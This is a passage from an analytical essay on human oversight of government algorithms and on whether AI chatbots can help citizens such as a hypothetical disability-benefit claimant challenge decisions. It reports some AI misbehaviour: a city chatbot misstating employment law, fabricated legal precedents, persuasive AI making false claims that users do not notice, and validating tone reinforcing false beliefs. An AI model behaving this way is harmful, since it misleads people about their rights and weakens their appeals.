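When a reviewer agrees with an algorithm, the record doesn't show how carefully she reviewed the case. A police officer may interview a woman, judge her to be in serious danger and then see that VioGén has rated her risk as high. The officer's agreement reflects a judgment she had already made. But if the officer looks at the rating first and moves on to the next form, she has reviewed very little.

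A very low override rate is more revealing if independent evidence shows how often the algorithm is wrong. Suppose the Polish profiles were wrong for 10% of people. If clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles, they corrected fewer than one mistake in ten, even if every change was right. The clerks' reasons for agreeing also suggest that many were not really assessing the profile.

Published rates can also miss some of officials' influence. An officer who thinks a score will be too low may answer an ambiguous question in a way that raises the score. The system then records agreement, though she in effect overrode it in advance. This could protect someone whom the questionnaire serves badly, but it also prevents anyone from checking or learning from her disagreement.

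### When people and AI work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call a small effect.

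The average covers tasks with different results, which matters for review. People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also lost accuracy on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

Review is most likely to reduce accuracy when an agency adopts an algorithm because it outperforms its staff and then relies on the same staff to correct it. Similarly, participants in the experiments on explanations would often have done better by accepting all the advice.

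These averages may not hold in government. Many of the experiments gave participants the same information as the AI, or less, whereas a caseworker can learn more by phoning an employer. The experiments also predate the best current models, which might widen the gap between AI and reviewers or might be better at flagging doubtful cases. Review can also serve purposes other than accuracy. A taxpayer may be entitled to put her case to somebody even if hearing her occasionally leads to a worse result. But an agency that keeps review for that reason should say so, and should not also claim that review makes the system more accurate.

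### Who prepares the file

A reviewer can base her decisions only on the information that reaches her. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares AI systems in government to the intermediaries of imperial China. Tang emperors, for example, began sending military orders through palace eunuchs to bypass the slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to move some reports ahead of others, so they influenced which problems the emperor treated as urgent, even though he still had the final say over everything put in front of him.

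Language models can now do similar work for an official. One program searches the records and chooses which documents to show her, and another summarises them and drafts a decision. If approving the draft takes five minutes and reading the records takes two hours, she will usually approve it without reading them, especially when other cases are waiting. Niu argues that formal approval then stays with the official while the real judgment moves to the software that filters and drafts. A reviewer who can spot a bad argument may still have no way to notice that the search omitted a letter that would have changed her mind.

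Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu's explanation is that efficient administrations deal with failures internally, so the public doesn't hear of them, but they may instead have fewer failures. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations. The data therefore offer weak support for the theory, though the mechanism is plausible without them.

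### Green's case against relying on oversight

Laws that require human oversight assume that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that the evidence does not support this assumption. Some policies forbid fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does with exceptions. Others require officials to keep their discretion or to exercise it meaningfully.

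His more original point is that these policies can do harm. Requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise reject, because its defenders can say that a person will catch its mistakes. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS partly because they remained free to disagree with it. If judges can't correct a poor score, their freedom to disagree makes the score more acceptable but doesn't improve the sentences.

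Green also thinks that oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. The vendor can say that its product only advises, and the agency can say that a trained official made the decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker who had five minutes and no access to the model, so the caseworker's presence mainly protects the people who designed and bought the system.

His claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The Allegheny call workers resisted faulty scores, and about a tenth of the judges in the bail study improved on the algorithm. But his conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that agencies can't assume their reviewers will succeed, which the evidence supports well.

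Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate public algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through some democratic process.

Chomanski's worry about voters who have little reason to learn about such systems applies to this last step. A public consultation on a bail score might attract only the vendor and a few campaigners. The proposal would still improve on current practice, because an agency would have to produce evidence that critics, journalists and courts could examine before anyone was harmed. At present, they often have to reconstruct that evidence after the harm has occurred.

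### What would make review work

Reviewers need enough time. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that people who review software-imposed bans on Gmail accounts have tight schedules and many cases. Someone who must clear 80 cases in a seven-hour day has about five minutes for each. This may be enough to check whether two income figures match, but not to phone three employers. A welfare office could instead let its staff spend an hour on each of the few cases where a mistake would do most harm, and tell the other claimants that nobody checks their results unless they ask.

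Reviewers also need information that the algorithm lacks, and they should record their own judgment before they see its output. An official who first sees a score of 9 out of 10 may read an ordinary file as suspicious. If she rates each file before seeing its score, she can look again at the cases where the two differ. This takes longer, so an agency might require it only for a random sample of cases, to find out what its staff would have decided without the algorithm.

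The fault in Allegheny County tested reviewers by accident, but an agency could run such a test deliberately. Airport security services already test the staff who watch X-ray screens by inserting images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags. A tax agency could mix old files with known outcomes into its inspectors' work, give some of those files wrong scores, and count how many wrong scores the inspectors caught and how many right ones they overturned. It would learn far more from these counts than from an override rate. Agencies should use closed or invented cases so that nobody loses a benefit or a child because of the test.

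Courts would need records to find out whether review took place. In *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems*, Ameen, Towfiq and colleagues (2026) describe what judges should be able to demand, including the rules for overriding the system, logs of its operation and a record of the human review in the individual case. They would give the person affected the main grounds for the decision and any problems with their data, while a court and its experts could examine technical details under protection. This partly answers Danaher's worry about expert rule, because the claimant can argue about the reasons and the facts while experts examine the system. The court could quash a decision if it found that the official had approved the output without properly considering it. Ameen and colleagues would sometimes let the court draw conclusions against an agency that had kept no logs.

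If someone used a language model to prepare the file, the record should also show which documents the model searched and which it left out. Niu recommends "auditable friction", deliberate pauses at which an official has to check something and leave evidence of the check. An agency could require her to open two of the original documents before approving a draft, but she might soon learn to open them without reading them, so the agency would still need to plant errors from time to time.

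Tests and records could also show that the reviewers catch almost no errors. The agency would then have to change their working conditions or accept that the algorithm is making the decisions. Accepting this could have legal consequences in Europe. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a score that officials draw on strongly may itself count as an automated decision, even if a caseworker signs every letter.

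## Can citizens be equipped to challenge algorithmic decisions?

Human review leaves the people affected by a decision dependent on someone else's competence. Danaher would prefer to strengthen those people's own abilities, so that they don't need an expert to explain what an algorithm did. He considers biomedical enhancement, citizens monitoring the authorities in turn, personal AI assistants, and merging with machines. The assistants were speculative when he wrote, but JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a recent UK survey in which 233 of 1,428 people with a legal dispute in the previous two years had asked a chatbot for help with it.

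### Better brains and more cameras

In 2013, Danaher proposed "epistemic enhancement", meaning biomedical interventions, such as drugs or brain implants, intended to improve people's ability to gain knowledge, including moral knowledge. People who could process more information and were less swayed by distorting emotions could take a larger part in public decisions. If everyone had access to the treatment, no elite could claim the right to rule because it knew better. A treatment that reduced unconscious bias might also let officials override algorithms without bringing back the prejudices that Zarsky hoped automation would remove.

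He now thinks this would not solve the problem of algocracy. He borrows the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between modest enhancement, which takes people up to or slightly beyond the best current human performance, and radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. Modest enhancement might let a baker understand whatever a good statistician understands, but even the statistician cannot understand a model that combines thousands of weak correlations. Existing treatments also have small and poorly understood effects, and the rich might get better ones first. Even enhanced people would have to learn how each system works.

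Sousveillance means watching from below, as citizens do when they record officials. Steve Mann, who founded the movement, argues that people whom an institution targets unfairly could respond with recordings instead of only their word, especially where freedom-of-information laws also give them access to the institution's internal rules. The writer David Brin suggested this as a reply to Morozov's worries about democracy. Danaher objects that a camera only collects data, and it cannot record why a model gave someone a high score.

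He is right about the model's reasoning, but many disputes are about facts. If an assessor writes that a disabled woman cooks without difficulty, and she has a recording of herself telling him the opposite, she can show that the decision rests on a false statement without knowing anything about the software.

### One refused benefit

The personal assistant adds interpretation to the recordings. Danaher imagines everyone having their own software to help them understand the other algorithms affecting their lives.

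A handbook by the charity CPAG gives the example of Preeti, who applies for Personal Independence Payment, a UK disability benefit, and is refused. She disagrees but feels too unwell to do anything. Months later her sister encourages her to see a welfare rights adviser, who helps her ask the department to reconsider and explain why the request is late.

Suppose Preeti has a chatbot instead of an adviser, and the same difficulties as a real claimant in Toth's *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules*. That claimant, a lecturer with autism and ADHD, relied on phone alarms and a smart speaker to remind her to eat, take her medication and stop food burning. She scored four of the eight points needed for a payment of £306 a month. A tribunal held that her devices did not count as aids because people without health conditions use them too. A senior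 judge ordered a fresh hearing, ruling that the tribunal had made a legal error because the test is whether a device helps someone overcome limitations caused by their condition.

A chatbot could help Preeti at almost every stage. It could explain the refusal in plain language and tell her that the department sometimes accepts late requests. The disability charity Scope advises claimants to use the decision letter, the statement of reasons and the assessment report to work out where they should have scored more points. They should consider whether they can do each activity safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as they need to and within a reasonable time. A chatbot could check the assessment against those criteria, flag that Preeti got no points for cooking because she "uses an alarm", find the judge's ruling and draft a letter.

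Only Preeti knows what happens when the alarm doesn't go off, and she may not realise that it matters. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers lack procedural knowledge and describe their cases differently from lawyers, and that language models perform poorly on such descriptions. An adviser would probably ask about the bad days, but with a chatbot Preeti might have to raise them herself.

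A good letter could help her a lot. Toth reports that claimants win 74% of the PIP appeals that reach a tribunal, although those who get that far may have stronger cases than those who give up. Claimants also wait nine months on average for a decision on a benefit appeal, and a better letter doesn't shorten that wait.

The chatbot can do all this because PIP has published rules and Preeti has the reasons for her decision in writing, so it can compare the two. Suppose the department had also run her claim through a model that rates some claims as doubtful, and the assessor had seen her rating before writing the report. The chatbot would have no access to that model, so it couldn't find out which facts raised her rating or whether the model treats other people with ADHD the same way. If she asked, it might offer a plausible guess that reads like an explanation. It could draft a request for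 the rating and the reasons behind it, but the department would have to supply them.

### Who holds the data

Danaher's first objection to personal assistants is the big data divide, which favours governments and companies over individuals. The divide matters less for facts about Preeti herself, because she knows more about her cooking than the department does. But she knows about only one of the department's decisions. If 500 people lost points because they used phone alarms, someone who could read all 500 letters would see that this was a policy, but each applicant would see only one refusal, which would look like an assessor's mistake.

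Services with many users can collect some of this evidence. In the United States, Joani Reisen's insurer stopped covering her ADHD medicine and rejected two appeals. According to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025), she then used Counterforce Health, a free service trained on successful appeals, to write an 11-page letter for her next appeal. A collection of successful appeals can show which arguments tend to win, but not whether an insurer wrongly refuses one group more often than another, because it leaves out everyone whose claim was approved without an appeal and everyone who gave up.

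Chatbots help people start a challenge by drafting letters for them. Insurers have recently denied nearly 20% of claims under Affordable Care Act plans, and patients have appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, according to PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*. In US federal courts, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. By 2025 it had risen to about 17%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). It rose most in suits that require a lot of drafting, as one would expect if chatbots were responsible.

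It is much less clear that more people get what they are owed. Malik (2026) reports in *An AI chatbot can explain your rights* that JUSTICE and its research partner examined 77 chatbot conversations about legal problems but could not establish whether they had helped to resolve the disputes. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit posts about using AI in legal disputes. People described a favourable outcome in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% when their opponent had one. These are users' own accounts, and opponents with lawyers may also have had better cases. Still, the figures give no reason to think that a chatbot makes up for an institution's advantages.

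Institutions can use AI too. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* reports that British public bodies are struggling with AI-written complaints, one about 200 pages long, and that some councils already use AI to summarise information. If the department used AI to summarise Preeti's letter, her point about the alarm might be lost before any official read it.

### Who builds the assistant

Few people can build their own assistant, so Danaher expects most to depend on the experts who can, which would bring back the threat of epistocracy. A public body might provide an assistant, but it could mislead people about their rights, including their rights against that body. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recount in *CIVI* that New York City's official chatbot told business owners they could fire employees who reported harassment.

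The Legal Services Board, a UK regulator, points out that someone using an AI legal tool directly may have neither the professional oversight nor the established complaints process available to a solicitor's client. Users also have little independent evidence for choosing between tools. A report described in Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice “not being measured”* found that claims about the performance of AI tools in the justice system were self-reported and unverified.

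Preeti can ignore her chatbot, try another or go to a charity, so she can rely on its developer without being ruled by it. Most people do look elsewhere as well. Only 6% used a chatbot and nothing else, according to Legal Futures' account of the JUSTICE research. A developer's influence is harder to notice when a chatbot leaves something out. If the popular chatbots all failed to mention a ground of appeal, thousands of people might never raise it.

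It therefore matters whether a developer has a reason to please the institution people are complaining about. In Australia, the National Justice Project and the University of New South Wales developed Hear Me Out, which helps people find the right complaints body and prepare their documents. Malik reports that its pilot assisted more than 400 complaints. A charity or university can make mistakes too, but a department that wants fewer appeals has a reason to leave mistakes in its own tool uncorrected.

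### The chess teams

Danaher also doubts that people who use an assistant well are really participating, and he uses chess as an example. After computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, people began to compete in teams with computers. Danaher could say at the time he wrote that these teams played the best chess in the world. The economist Tyler Cowen and others took them as a model for how people could stay useful at work.

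Danaher draws a gloomier lesson from human-computer chess teams. The best teams did not have the humans who understood chess best, and top players could even be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. He argues that if people succeed by deferring, personal assistants might hasten algocracy by turning citizens into recipients of a machine's advice.

His evidence came from a book published in 2013, and chess programs have become far stronger since. A human partner probably has little left to correct. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and have days to think about a move, top-level games now mostly end in draws. A person might still add something by choosing which lines to analyse, but the old claim that human-computer teams are clearly better than the best programs is no longer a safe basis for optimism.

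Chess differs from Preeti's appeal, though, because the player and the program have the same information. Like the tax inspector who knew about the bakery's coffee sales, Preeti has facts that her chatbot lacks, so she can contribute even if it is much better at law than she is.

Deferring to a chatbot sometimes helps the person who defers. In TechRadar's *‘I did it all with the help of AI’*, Rafal Gorfal describes a three-year dispute over a parking charge. He came to ask ChatGPT what to do every time he got a letter, and the parking company dropped the case weeks before the hearing. But he had made his main argument, that a queue and a payment app had delayed him, before he turned to the chatbot.

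Using AI to challenge a decision can also go badly. A driver appealing a London parking penalty cited seven legal precedents, but five did not exist and the other two were wrongly described, according to IBTimes UK's *Drivers Using AI to Beat Parking Fines Exposed*. HCR Law's *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* (2026) describes a man who submitted an unchecked 300-page argument written by ChatGPT and suggested that the other side look for the errors. The appeal tribunal called this "entirely unacceptable".

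Liu and colleagues measured how often AI models might make such mistakes about public services. They gave ten models with web search 4,097 multiple-choice questions on government rules and services in Canada, the United States and Australia. The best model answered 78.3% correctly. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of the questions. On average, the models did worse on questions about local government (56.7%) than on those about federal government (65.6%).

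A letter may depend on several answers at once. If it relies on five, and each has an independent 78.3% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.783^5\approx 0.29$$

At the human rate of 92.7%, it would be about 68%. The models dated from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do better. The five people were also probably more careful than someone too ill to open her post would be.

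The researchers traced 72.1% of the failures to the model not searching or not finding the right page. So Preeti could avoid many errors by giving her chatbot the department's letter and the official guidance, and by opening each source it cites. She would then defer to the chatbot on how to write her own letter, while checking the letter's claims herself.

### Being convinced and understanding

Preeti might find the chatbot's account of her case completely convincing and still not understand it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, preprint first released in June) shows how wide the gap between being convinced and understanding can be. Participants discussed British policy questions by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

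The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers restricted them to messages of human length and speed. Under those restrictions, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

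The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as true ones were. A person's feeling that an AI has explained something well is therefore poor evidence that she understands it.

The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, whereas Preeti wants an explanation. AI can also inform people, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and others which found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves. But Preeti already wants to believe the refusal was wrong, and she may not know enough to notice a false claim about PIP. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports a similar concern, that chatbots'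 friendly, validating tone can reinforce false beliefs.

Preeti may also lose conviction before her hearing, which could be nine months away. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the follow-up didn't measure what they remembered or understood.

A better test of her understanding would be to close the chat and see whether she can tell the panel why an ordinary phone alarm counts as an aid, and whether she sees that the argument doesn't work for an alarm that merely wakes her for work. If she can do this, she has a reason she can use and defend. But if she can only read out the letter, she is relying on the chatbot's reasoning, and Danaher's worry about deference is justified in her case.

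### Could the assistant be part of her mind?

Some philosophers would reply that the line between Preeti's understanding and her chatbot's is less sharp than this suggests. According to the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, people's mental processes can extend into the tools they use. The thesis draws on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. A notebook that plays the role memory usually plays can count as part of someone's memory. Danaher says his email folder might be an example. So Preeti's understanding of the benefit rules might partly consist of processes in her chatbot.

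Danaher answers that the thesis is too controversial to support a solution to a serious political problem. He also thinks that even if it were true, it would not be enough, because legitimate participation requires people to consciously understand the reasons for a decision. When he does a hard sum on a calculator, he does not consciously understand the operations it performs, and he sees no reason why a more complicated algorithm would be different.

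This seems right about reasons but too demanding about the steps. If Preeti uses a calculator to show that the department has underpaid her by £40, she needs to know which figures she entered and why the total matters, but she doesn't need to do the arithmetic in her head. Similarly, she doesn't need to know how her chatbot found the judge's ruling, as long as she understands what the judge decided and why it applies to her. The chatbot can teach her that, and she then understands it herself, so we don't need to decide whether the chatbot is part of her mind.

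Danaher's last possibility, which he calls highly speculative, is to merge people with machines, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain or copying minds onto computers. He adds that a copied mind might understand opaque algorithms no better than the original did, so people might have to join their minds to the algorithms. It is unclear whether there would then be any separate individuals left to participate in politics.

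### Registers, audits and panels

All of these proposals equip individuals, but no individual could find out alone which systems the government uses or how their errors are distributed. Danaher does not develop collective remedies such as public registers, independent audits and citizens' panels.

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers of algorithms, which initially covered only a few systems. Helsinki listed four chatbots and a library system, and Amsterdam's entries included a program that estimates the probability of illegal holiday letting, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. The Netherlands now has a national Algorithm Register, which has listed more than 1,400 entries, some for systems no longer in use. The government presents the register as a way to regain public trust after the childcare benefits scandal,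 according to NL Digital Government.

A Dutch benefit claimant can learn from the register, for example, that an agency checks whether people receiving social assistance also have student finance, which they must use first. If her benefit stopped unexpectedly, she could ask whether the check had matched her with the wrong record, though the entry wouldn't show what happened in her own case.

A register can also list only the systems that officials know about. Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist for Amsterdam, said setting up the city's register had been "pretty difficult" and that there were many hidden algorithms in the city, according to Cities Today. The same article quotes researchers calling the early registers "unbearably light". The number of entries shows how much agencies have published, but not whether anyone has used an entry to get a decision changed.

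Audits have had clearer effects. Ziad Obermeyer's team found that a health algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. An outside study of Epic's sepsis tool found it much less accurate than the company had claimed, and Epic later stopped selling the standard version. A patient with a chatbot could not have discovered either fault from her own file, because the auditors needed thousands of records, which an agency or company may refuse to provide.

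A citizens' panel could deal with questions that an audit leaves open. Suppose an audit finds that the model flagging PIP claims as doubtful catches 100 false claims a year and subjects 900 honest claimants to extra checks. Technical expertise alone can't settle whether that is acceptable. The department could choose 30 people at random, pay them for several days, and let them question its staff, the auditors and claimants before making a recommendation. Unlike most voters, panel members would have the time and a reason to learn how the system works.

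A panel of thirty citizens can't represent everyone affected, whoever selects the expert witnesses can influence the result, and the department could ignore the panel. Requiring the department to publish a reasoned reply would make the panel harder to ignore. But this is an argument about what panels could do, and evidence that they had changed how agencies use algorithms would be more convincing.

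### Combining review with enhancement

Danaher tentatively concludes that the most viable answer may be to combine human review with human enhancement, which could include partnerships with machines. A legal right to review could restrict agencies to systems that the most capable people can understand. Enhancement could then bring everyone else up to that level, so that citizens wouldn't have to depend on an elite.

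He is not very hopeful about it. He thinks the legal half might be relatively easy, but doubts that enhancement will arrive and spread in time. Systems might also become so complex that even the most capable people could not understand them.

So far, chatbots have spread quickly but unevenly, without anyone needing a drug or an implant. Among the people with legal disputes in the JUSTICE survey, 26% of the youngest group (18 to 24) had turned to a chatbot, but only 10% of people between 55 and 64 had. The law has moved more slowly, since the European Union has postponed its duties on high-risk systems.

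The two halves also depend on each other more closely than Danaher's summary suggests. If the law made the department disclose Preeti's rating and the facts that raised it, her chatbot could help her compare those facts with her own records, and a tribunal could decide who was right. Otherwise, she could send the department an excellent letter about cooking and phone alarms without ever learning that the rating existed.
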